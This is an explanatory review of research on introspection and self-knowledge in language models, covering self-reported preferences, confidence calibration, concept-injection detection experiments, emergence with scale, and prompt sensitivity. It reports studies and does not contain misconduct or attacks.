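Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this to test GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute i has a random weight wᵢ between −100 and +100, and the character takes the option with the higher score:

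score = Σ wᵢ × (value of attribute i).

The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. They learned to choose nearly as intended, and the weights implied by their later choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights. In fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
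|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The smaller model did as well as the larger one, so this comparison gives no evidence that scale matters, although OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either. Training on reports made a much larger difference. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had for characters outside the fine-tuning data, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

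The researchers are agnostic about whether this is introspection. Learning to choose high ceilings may also teach a model to say that high ceilings matter, without the model drawing on whatever drives its choices. Anyone with a record of the choices can also estimate the weights by regression, as the researchers did, so an outsider is at little disadvantage.

In another experiment, fine-tuning made self-description worse. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by SFT on edited recipes, and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for leaving the ingredients out.

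| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Ingredients it names as avoided (of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Mentions at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The last row suggests that the model can't list its banned ingredients because it has learned to suppress their names, even when describing other people's cooking. Plunkett's models didn't have this problem because nothing in their training discouraged the words they needed for a report. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training data did not restore the ability to list the banned ingredients.

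When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted its later recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for always predicting the usual outcome for each ingredient. This question is almost the same as asking for a recipe, so the trained suppression would affect both answers in the same way. The high score shows that the model behaves consistently, which it could do without knowing that it has a constraint. The study covers a single 8B model, so it provides no evidence about scale.

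### What calibration measures

A model can also report its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual standard, which is that when a model assigns a probability of 80%, it should be right 80% of the time. A model is well calibrated if it meets this standard at every level of confidence.

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to tell questions the model will get right from questions it will get wrong. Take three invented models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly:

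- **Model A** states 70% confidence every time.
- **Model B** states 99% on every question it gets right and 90% on every question it gets wrong.
- **Model C** states 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right.

| | Average confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Model B | +26 points | 1.00 | 0.24 |
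| Model C | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reflects only its average accuracy and doesn't show which answers are wrong. Model B is badly overconfident, yet its confidence scores still separate all of its mistakes from its correct answers. When researchers find that a larger model is "better calibrated", it matters whether its confidence has moved closer to its actual accuracy or has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

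### Size, post-training and calibration

Early results suggested that scale helps. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Saurav Kadavath, reported in 2022 that larger models were better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it gave a similar probability.

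These probabilities came from the models' outputs, not from what they said about themselves. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next token, so a base model can be well calibrated without being able to say whether it knows something. Binder and colleagues point out that such calibration doesn't imply that a model can predict, before answering, whether it will be right.

Later work weakens the case for a link between size and calibration in base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers, counting different wordings of the same answer together. Calibration didn't depend significantly on the size of the base model, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

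Post-training can damage a model's calibration. OpenAI reported this for GPT-4 in 2023, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared three 7B models from one lineage to see which stage of training causes the damage. The base model and the version after SFT were fairly well calibrated, but the version after DPO was not.

The study explains the difference by the loss that each stage minimizes. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time and the model gives it probability p. In pretraining and SFT, the average loss is

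−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7, so the training rewards an honest probability. The DPO loss keeps falling as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly over the rejected one, and nothing in it marks 70% as the right place to stop.

Olmo first detected injected concepts accurately at the DPO stage. DPO can therefore improve one kind of self-report while distorting the probabilities that another kind might draw on, so asking whether post-training helps or harms self-knowledge in general is misleading.

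Some of the damage looks repairable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusted the confidence of post-trained models using a pretrained model as a reference. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21.2% to 7.0% in GPT-4o, and from 25.2% to 5.4% in a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT and DPO. Since the correction removed most of the error, post-training probably distorted the scale of the probabilities more than it destroyed the information in them.

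### Stated confidence in recent models

Most recent studies ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. Small models do this very badly. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Among commercial models, the clearest evidence that size helps comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Within a generation, the larger model consistently had the better (lower) Brier score. Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet at each release, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 against 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite did worse than a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875. Flash-Lite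 was also one of the newest models tested, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better calibration.

Part of this benefit comes from higher accuracy. A model with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence gets a Brier score of a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Only the further improvement to 0.103 reflects its ability to tell them apart.

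Michael and colleagues found less benefit from size. The 11 models they tested were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one task, the models estimated a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and gave a probability that the estimate was within a given number of years of the true age. The 70B Llama had a larger calibration error than the 8B version (0.185 against 0.142).

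Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average error of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for chat models. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and its chat model V3 on the same base model, which makes them the most useful pair to compare. R1 had an error of 0.031 and V3 had 0.124, so post-training must account for the difference, either directly or by making R1 reason for longer. GPT-5 also had a worse Brier score on ConfidenceBench at its lowest reasoning setting (0.141) than at its standard one (0.117).

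Predicting success before starting a task is harder. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better than less capable ones at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were better at this and less overconfident, but most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at telling which tasks they could solve.

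On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and the reasoning models had no advantage. Reasoning did help on the lifespan task, perhaps because that task only requires knowing how much lifespans vary, while an agent halfway through a repair has to judge the quality of its own work.

More recent models can still badly overestimate their chances of solving the hardest problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). Its forecasts averaged 61.7% on the 87 that turned out to be suitable, but it solved only nine (10.3%), with proofs checked by computer. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always forecasting 50%.

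The forecasts still had some value as a ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70, and the AUROC was 0.714. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, so the forecasts may separate solved from unsolved problems anywhere from slightly to strongly. The selection of problems also exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems it rates highly will pick many that it has overrated, even if its errors across all problems would balance out.

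Differences in question difficulty complicate comparisons between model generations. Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest lifespan questions, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Researchers tend to give newer models harder problems, so published results can continue to show overconfidence even if newer models would do better than older ones on the same questions.

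### Acting on confidence

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it may partly be imitating how people talk about confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by borrowing a method from research on animals, which can't state a percentage but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. If the model knows its limits, it should keep the questions it got right in an earlier test and delegate the rest. Ackerman measured how well earlier correctness predicted the choice after controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length. The effect was significant in many models and generally larger in newer ones. But the strongest correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9%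 of the variation in choices.

Capability didn't determine which model did best. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose team did better than either member working alone. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in Lindsey's injection tests, did poorly and gave contradictory reasons for its choices. Detecting injections and acting on uncertainty may be largely separate abilities, or Opus 4.1's post-training may have taught it only the first.

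In the Second Chance Game, a model learns that its previous answer to a question was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. As a control, Ackerman told the model only that its response had been lost. Only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did none of the other explanations Ackerman tested account for the results on both question sets. All three models come from OpenAI and one of them is small, which suggests that post-training matters more than size. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

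### Guessing as a policy

What a model does with its uncertainty also depends on what training has rewarded. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − c(1 − p), so a model should answer whenever

p > c / (1 + c).

A model should always guess if wrong answers lose no points, but if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Two models with the same self-knowledge can therefore behave very differently.

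In late 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results from its test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 on 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. The rate alone can't establish that Gemini knows its limits far better than the other two.

In a hypothetical example, a model is asked 200 questions. It has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 100 correctly and a 20% chance for each of the other 100. The table shows the expected results of three hypothetical policies. The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined.

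| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 110 | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| Answer only the 100 easier questions | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Decline nine questions in ten at random | 11 | 9 | 180 | 5% |

The first two models could have the same self-knowledge and differ only in their policy on when to decline a question. The third has the lowest guessing rate but uses no self-knowledge. To separate policy from knowledge, researchers would have to make each model answer the questions it declined and see whether it does worse on them than on the ones it chose to answer.

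Developers seem to instill different policies on when to answer. In the Delegate Game, OpenAI's models tended to answer themselves in nearly every condition, and some models hardly ever deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman attributes this partly to post-training. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% would be consistent with the same tendency, though a year of new model releases separates the two results.

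Experience can also make a model more cautious without making it better at predicting which tasks it can do. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with even odds that the model could do the work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.

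### Confidence without introspection

A model can achieve good calibration, good discrimination and a low guessing rate without consulting its own state, because it can often judge difficulty from the question alone. The lifespan task is an extreme case, since public mortality tables determine the correct confidence, which would be the same for any model that gave the same estimate. In the conjecture study, a mathematician who knew roughly what current models can do might have ranked the problems just as well. Even a model that declines questions about obscure subjects and answers those about famous ones may be relying on how well known the subject is.

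The Delegate Game is better protected because Ackerman controlled for several visible signs of difficulty, but no list of such signs is complete. The models also relied heavily on these signs, and nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at them.

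A stricter test would apply the self-prediction design to confidence. Researchers would train a second model on the first model's record of successes and failures, then check which model better predicts the first model's results on new questions. Binder and colleagues describe this comparison and report that Kadavath's team had tried it on models of roughly GPT-3's ability, with mixed but mostly positive results. Running it on several sizes of one model family, before and after post-training, would show whether the gains in calibration come from better access to the model's own state or a better sense of which questions are hard.

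## Whether the ability is emergent, narrow or fragile

People often describe introspection in language models as emergent, narrow and fragile. All three descriptions go back to Lindsey, who put "emergent" in the paper's title, acknowledged that the mechanisms might be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized", and called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". "Emergent" can mean that nobody trained for the ability or that it appears suddenly as models grow, and these two claims need different evidence.

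### An ability nobody trained for

The ability to detect injected concepts is mostly emergent in the sense that it arises without direct training. Anthropic didn't train Claude to detect them, and Olmo acquired some of the ability from ordinary preference data. Lindsey points out that models never encounter an injection in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose.

The planted-word experiment fits less well. Anthropic trains Claude to resist words that a user inserts into its responses, so some of its skill at disowning them comes directly from training. But Claude also seems to check the word against its earlier activations, which it was not trained to do. Lindsey suggests that this check grew out of a generally useful ability to track how likely each piece of text is given what came before.

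Naphade and colleagues tried to produce self-prediction as a by-product of fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 questions to use randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its answers. They then asked it questions that had not appeared in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and it predicted the assigned words better than it had before fine-tuning. But the model could answer only with one of the 50 assigned words. A learned association between a familiar question and its assigned word could therefore produce the right answer, even if the model did not treat the new question as being about itself.

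### A sudden appearance with scale

The second meaning comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. *Emergence* (2025) quotes this definition. On the tasks Wei and colleagues studied, models performed at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. This made abilities hard to forecast, because test results from small models didn't indicate what larger ones would do.

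In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument as saying that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump, while the probability the model assigns to the right answer improves smoothly.

The injected-thoughts test is scored all-or-nothing in this way. A reply passes only if it is coherent, claims an injection, names the right concept, and does not mention the concept before claiming the injection. If these four steps are independent and a model passes each with probability p, its overall success rate is p⁴.

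| Pass rate at each step | Overall success | Expected successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6% | 3 |
| 70% | 24% | 12 |
| 90% | 66% | 33 |

The pass rate rises by 20 points from each row to the next, but overall success rises by about 5 points, then 18, then 42. The model in the first row would usually score zero in 50 trials and appear to lack the ability. On these assumptions, a model needs a pass rate of 67% at each step to succeed in 20% of trials, as Opus 4.1 does, and 47% to succeed in 5%. A moderate difference at each step could therefore produce a fourfold difference in the published score.

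In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent. If each trial either passed all four steps or failed all four, a 50% pass rate at each step would give 50% overall success, and the curve would not bend. Publishing the pass rate for each step would show how much of the difference between models comes from multiplying these rates.

Smooth improvement on an underlying measure doesn't settle whether an ability is emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a binary score but improves continuously on a finer one. The binary score may matter more to someone who wants to rely on a model's reports, since a report that names the wrong concept is of little use even if the model came close to the right one.

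Later work also complicates Schaeffer's argument. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some tipping points remain under continuous measures. They tie these points to pretraining loss (the average error in predicting the next token) rather than model size. But the survey also cites two models that differed greatly in what they could do even though they predicted text equally well.

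Pretraining loss can't fully explain introspection either. Olmo's net detection went from negative to positive during DPO, after pretraining had finished. A low enough loss might be necessary, but the base models tested so far show that it isn't sufficient.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that sudden jumps in ability were real, but that the model size at which they happened was partly a matter of chance. Its experiments used small models and partly reinitialized larger ones, trained repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, with the same data and settings, performance followed a smooth trend with size for some starting points and jumped suddenly for others. Developers normally release one training run at each size, so a jump between two released models might not recur if the developer trained them again.

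### Whether there is a threshold at 2 to 3 billion parameters

Hahami and colleagues give the most specific threshold, claiming that introspection "emerges reliably at 2–3B parameters". Peak scores in their ten-sentence test do seem to jump. The 1B Llama did little better than guessing at its best setting, while the 3B and 8B models were always right at theirs. But scores averaged over all settings rise only gradually with model size.

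There could still be a threshold despite the gradual change in the averages, since averaging over many unsuitable settings can hide a sharp change at a few suitable ones. The scoring could also make gradual improvement look like a jump, because it counts only the sentence number with the highest logit. A model that gives the right sentence a probability of 19% and another sentence 20% gets no credit. The average log probability of the right number would show whether the 1B model was close to succeeding or had no information.

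The claim's main weakness is that it rests on few models. The smallest Gemma in the study, with about 2 billion parameters, already performed above chance, so the results don't show at what size the ability appears in Gemma models. Only the 1B Llama failed, and it learned the task after fine-tuning. A convincing test would need several sizes below 3 billion parameters and ideally more than one training run of each.

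In Naphade and colleagues' study, an open 70-billion-parameter Llama has the best scores on two of the four tasks, predicting its own words and predicting its choice after reasoning. This fits poorly with their description of introspective abilities as emergent in the most advanced closed models. The results published so far show that introspection can appear without training aimed at it, but not that it appears abruptly at a particular model size.

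### Layers and tasks in Opus 4.1

An ability is narrow if it works for some kinds of internal state or some questions but not others. In Opus 4.1, the experiments on detecting injected thoughts and on telling thoughts from text both worked best with injections at the same layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. For disowning a planted word, the best layer was only slightly past halfway, and injecting at the two-thirds layer had no useful effect.

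Lindsey interprets the difference as a sign that Claude uses different mechanisms for different introspective tasks. This seems likely, especially because the two later experiments used almost the same conversation. But the evidence is indirect, because Lindsey computed each concept vector at the layer where it was injected. Changing the layer therefore changes both the vector and the injection point, so the best layer depends partly on where the network represents the concept in a form the task can use.

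In a control for the planted-word task, Lindsey injected the concept after the planted answer, while Claude processed the user's question about whether it had meant to say the word. This did not make Claude more willing to accept the word. Its answer thus depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared, not just on a general sense that the concept was present.

### Which concepts a model detects

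Lindsey also compared categories of concepts, using 50 vectors for each. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", though it had some success in every category.

Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors. Lindsey had to make them as long as a concept vector at strength 8 to get any detections, whereas concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. Even at that length, Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100. A random vector has no correct name, so this figure presumably counts detection alone, while the 20% for concept vectors also requires naming the concept. If so, the gap in detection is wider than 20 to 9.

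At strength 4, the model detected reversed concept vectors, which point in the opposite direction, about as well as the originals. Reversed vectors have no obvious meaning, and the model's guesses about them, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Detection therefore doesn't require a recognizable concept. It seems to depend on whether the vector lies along an axis the network already uses.

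Open models also detect some concepts more reliably than others. In Macar and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. Both are concrete nouns, so abstractness can't explain the difference. Macar and colleagues also ruled out differences in vector length.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept into one of ten marked words, or injected nothing, and asked the model to give the word's label or answer "none". Averaged over several sets of labels, the chat versions of Qwen (4 billion parameters), Llama (8 billion) and Gemma (12 billion) found the right word 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length instead, the models did worse than guessing.

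Each attention layer contains several heads, which independently move information between positions. In each model, a group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which position. When the researchers copied in gate-head outputs from one injection and router-head outputs from another, the answer usually matched the injection that supplied the router-head outputs. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position.

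An attention head compares a query at its own position with a key at every other position, then collects values from the positions it selects. An injection changes the key and value at the altered word. For concepts that the models located well, these changes aligned more closely with the directions the gate heads respond to than they did for other concepts. The size of the changes differed less between the two groups. If the heads respond only to certain directions, the models would detect only some injected concepts.

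The accuracy figures are weak evidence about other concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

### One mechanism or several

Lindsey's simplest explanation for the Claude results is several separate circuits, each supporting one narrow ability and sometimes borrowing from processes that have nothing to do with introspection:

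- **Injected thoughts.** A detector of unusual activations, possibly limited to certain directions, compares the model's state with what the context would normally produce.
- **Thoughts and text.** Different attention heads retrieve the words on the page and the more abstract contents of later layers, and the wording of the request determines which heads act.
- **Planted words.** Some heads compare a word in the reply with the model's earlier prediction of what it would say.
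- **Control on request.** The instruction to think about a word marks it as worth attending to, so other heads carry it forward.

None of these requires a general system that monitors the model's thoughts and answers arbitrary questions about them. This explanation would be doubtful if disabling one component damaged all four abilities, or if training on one ability improved the rest. A strong correlation across many models between scores on the different tasks would be weaker evidence against it, because general capability could raise all the scores together.

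The evidence on whether performance correlates across introspection tasks is mixed. Opus 4 and 4.1 led three of Lindsey's four experiments, as we would expect if the tasks shared a mechanism. In Naphade and colleagues' tests, however, success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average mainly because it was good at recognizing which question had produced its answer, and it was less good at predicting its own words or choices. Training on sentence localization transferred to comparing injection strengths at some settings, but those two tasks are so similar that a single narrow circuit could perform both.

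Comparing the studies of open models gives some support for separate circuits. Macar and colleagues found that no individual attention head mattered to yes-or-no detection in Gemma 3 27B, and that an MLP block had the largest effect. Zou and colleagues found a clear role for heads in the smaller Gemma. One reason may be that their task injects the concept at a distant word, so attention has to carry the evidence to the answer. In the yes-or-no test, the injection is also present where the answer begins. The methods also differ, since Zou and colleagues chose groups of heads for their joint effect.

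Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the best reason to doubt that introspective abilities are completely separate. It describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, called the J-space, each linked to a particular word. Claude can report what these patterns contain and change them on request, but it is less able to report its other internal patterns. If this is right, reporting a thought and controlling one use the same patterns, although Lindsey had suggested a different circuit for each.

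Several circuits could still read from a shared store. The injected-thoughts test also requires more than reporting that "bread" is in the store, because the model must detect that it doesn't belong there. An experiment could connect the two accounts by disabling the J-space and repeating all four of Lindsey's tests. If only some of the abilities got worse, the others would have to rely on something else.

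### Changes of wording in Opus 4.1

A fragile ability breaks down under small changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts in each experiment and warns that the results may depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

In one variation, Lindsey left out the explanation of injected thoughts and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 said yes on 42% of injection trials and on 20% of trials without an injection. Only two of the 50 responses to injections suggested introspection. One described architectural spaces after an injection of "amphitheaters", and the other described different textures of remembering after an injection of "memories".

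The 42% counts every yes, including those Claude would have given without an injection, but some press reports treated it as a success rate. Particle.news' *Anthropic Paper Probes Introspection in LLMs, Finds Limited, Inconsistent Signals* reported that Claude identified injected concepts about 20% of the time, "rising to 42%" with the simpler question. The comparable figure actually fell to 4% with that question.

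The vaguer question made Claude more likely to say yes and also seems to have lowered its sensitivity (d′). A 42% hit rate and a 20% false-positive rate correspond to a d′ of about 0.6. With the full explanation, a 20% success rate and no false positives in 100 trials imply a d′ of at least about 1.0, even though success there also requires naming the concept. So Claude seems to use the information better when it knows what to look for, although the 0.6 estimate has a wide margin of error because it comes from 50 trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a code-tuned Qwen model also did far better once the prompt explained how introspection might work.

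The test of whether models can tell thoughts from text was sensitive to a much smaller change. Its prompt told the model to "Answer immediately", and Lindsey observed informally, without publishing figures, that the Opus models did substantially worse without those words. Lindsey therefore treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists and does not claim that it is general.

When Lindsey invited Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, its detection rate was 18% in 50 trials, which is indistinguishable from the original 20%.

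### Seven versions of the prompt

Macar and colleagues ran the most systematic check. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B seven versions of the prompt, keeping the injection layer and strength fixed for each model.

| Version | What the prompt does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Explains injections and says they happen on half of trials | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Offers a free choice of concept if nothing is detected | Moderate detection, no false positives |
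| Skeptical | Says falsely that only 20% of trials have an injection, and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalizes any mention of a concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Requires a fixed format, such as "Detection: Yes" | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, "on the tip of your tongue" | Less detection and more false positives |
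| Unprompted | Doesn't mention injections and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | Less detection and more false positives |

Macar and colleagues call the ability behaviorally robust. That fits the first four versions, which change the model's incentives and expectations considerably. The skeptical version is the most impressive, because the model still detects injections despite having two reasons to answer no. "Robust" is too strong for the last two versions, which describe injections vaguely or not at all, as in Lindsey's question about anything unusual. In all three models, detection works across many changes of wording but depends on a clear description of what might have happened. This dependence is a serious limit outside the laboratory, where nobody would know in advance which disturbance to describe.

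The labels used for answers can also affect the results. In Zou and colleagues' task, Llama-3.1-8B found the altered word 72% of the time when digits labeled the words in their normal order, and 36% when the digits were shuffled, still well above the 10% expected from guessing among the ten words. Shuffling also clearly changed the model's readiness to report an injection. It reported one on 87% of trials that had none, up from 30%. Part of the apparent fragility of the ability is therefore a shift in the threshold for reporting, and a yes-or-no test can't easily separate the two.

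### What two models can show about robustness and scale

Macar and colleagues note that the result with the structured format is consistent with introspection being more robust in larger models. Qwen3-235B also detected more injections than Gemma with several of the other prompts. But even if size made no difference to robustness, the larger model would do better half the time on any prompt that separated the two. Trying seven prompts also made it more likely that at least one would produce a difference.

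Besides the difference in size, Alibaba and Google trained the two models on different data with different post-training. A rigid answer format also tests how well a model follows instructions, as well as whether it detects anything. Even the difference in size is ambiguous, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 27 billion that Gemma uses.

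Comparisons across model families can easily mislead. Of the three models Zou and colleagues tested, the 12B Gemma was the most accurate, but the 4B Qwen beat the 8B Llama. Size would have appeared to help if they had tested only Llama and Gemma, and to hurt if they had tested only Qwen and Llama.

A much better test would run the seven prompts on every size of model in one family, with the injection strength set separately for each model. It would measure how much each model's sensitivity varies between prompts, because a larger model could have a higher average and still fail whenever the prompt gave a vague description. Testing several paraphrases of each prompt would show whether "structured" and "hints" are different conditions or just unlucky wordings.

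## What the evidence predicts for future models

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best on Lindsey's tests, and three possible explanations lead to different forecasts. If introspection grows with general capability, later models should be better at it under most kinds of training. If it depends mainly on post-training, it could rise or fall from one release to the next. The apparent trend could also be an effect of how the tests work, because stronger models may follow instructions better or stay coherent under stronger injections. In that case, higher scores in future models might have little to do with introspection.

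### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows what we should expect from three experiments under each hypothesis. Sensitivity here means d′.

| Experiment | If capability drives it | If post-training drives it | If the tests create the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger base model gets the same post-training | Sensitivity rises | Sensitivity stays about the same | Scores rise, but the gain shrinks when injection dose and task difficulty match |
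| One base model gets different post-training | The threshold for saying yes moves, but sensitivity changes little | Sensitivity changes a lot | Scores change, but different prompts rank the versions differently |
| Researchers apply stricter controls | More capable models keep their lead | Differences between post-trained versions remain | Most differences disappear |

No one seems to have run injection tests on base models of several sizes with identical post-training. The closest evidence comes from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave copies of a chat model odd habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and trained a single adapter, a small set of added parameters, that made each copy describe its own habit when asked. They repeated this training on three sizes of Qwen3 and tested habits left out of the adapter's training. Accuracy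 rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

Size alone did not make these models describe their habits, but the same training had a much greater effect on a larger model. Neither the capability hypothesis nor the post-training hypothesis alone explains this result. The result is only a rough guide to introspection, because a habit is a disposition stored in the parameters, not a momentary pattern of activations. A larger model may also learn the habit more thoroughly, or just be better at putting it into words.

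Experiments that vary the post-training of a single base model mostly support the post-training hypothesis, because accurate detection appeared only after post-training in both Olmo and Gemma. But weakening Gemma's refusals may have changed only its threshold for saying yes, as the capability hypothesis predicts.

Stricter controls have given mixed results. A general bias towards answering yes explained the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Llama 3.1 405B, as we would expect if introspection improves with capability. But models with up to 70 billion parameters passed the ordinary test and failed when they had to distinguish an injection from an obsession planted in the prompt. Singh and colleagues argue that a convincing test must give different results depending on whether a model represents its own state or only reacts to it. The published comparisons between model sizes don't seem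 to meet that standard.

All three hypotheses can be partly true. The results so far best fit a combination in which post-training largely determines whether a model reports its states, and capability limits how good those reports can get. If so, progress would be uneven. A more capable model could score lower than its predecessor because it was trained to deny inner states, and a change in preference data could raise scores without a larger model.

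### The case for growth

Lindsey writes that introspection may keep developing as models become more capable, partly because the most capable models tested scored best. The main objection is that these were two closely related models from one product line, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

Another premise is that tracking its own states helps a model with tasks developers do train for. Lindsey suggests that the ability to report thoughts may have developed from modeling the characters in training text, since a model that represents what a character is thinking can better predict what the character will say. IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* quotes David Cox of IBM Research as "not entirely surprised" that models can monitor their internal processes, insofar as this makes them better at the task they are trained on.

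Shiller starts from the opposite expectation, that current training methods are unlikely to produce introspection. Shiller's earlier argument for this view went through the stages of training. In pretraining, a model predicts text that others wrote, so understanding people helps it more than understanding itself. Training on human preferences rewards knowing what users like. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers might reward noticing that an approach has stalled, but a model can often notice this by rereading what it has written.

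Shiller also argues that a model able to report one kind of state may not be able to report others, because each may need its own mechanism. And a model with good access to its states might not use that access when writing the assistant's replies. Nearly all the first-person text it learned from was about somebody else, so little in its training would lead it to treat "I" as referring to the network that is predicting the words.

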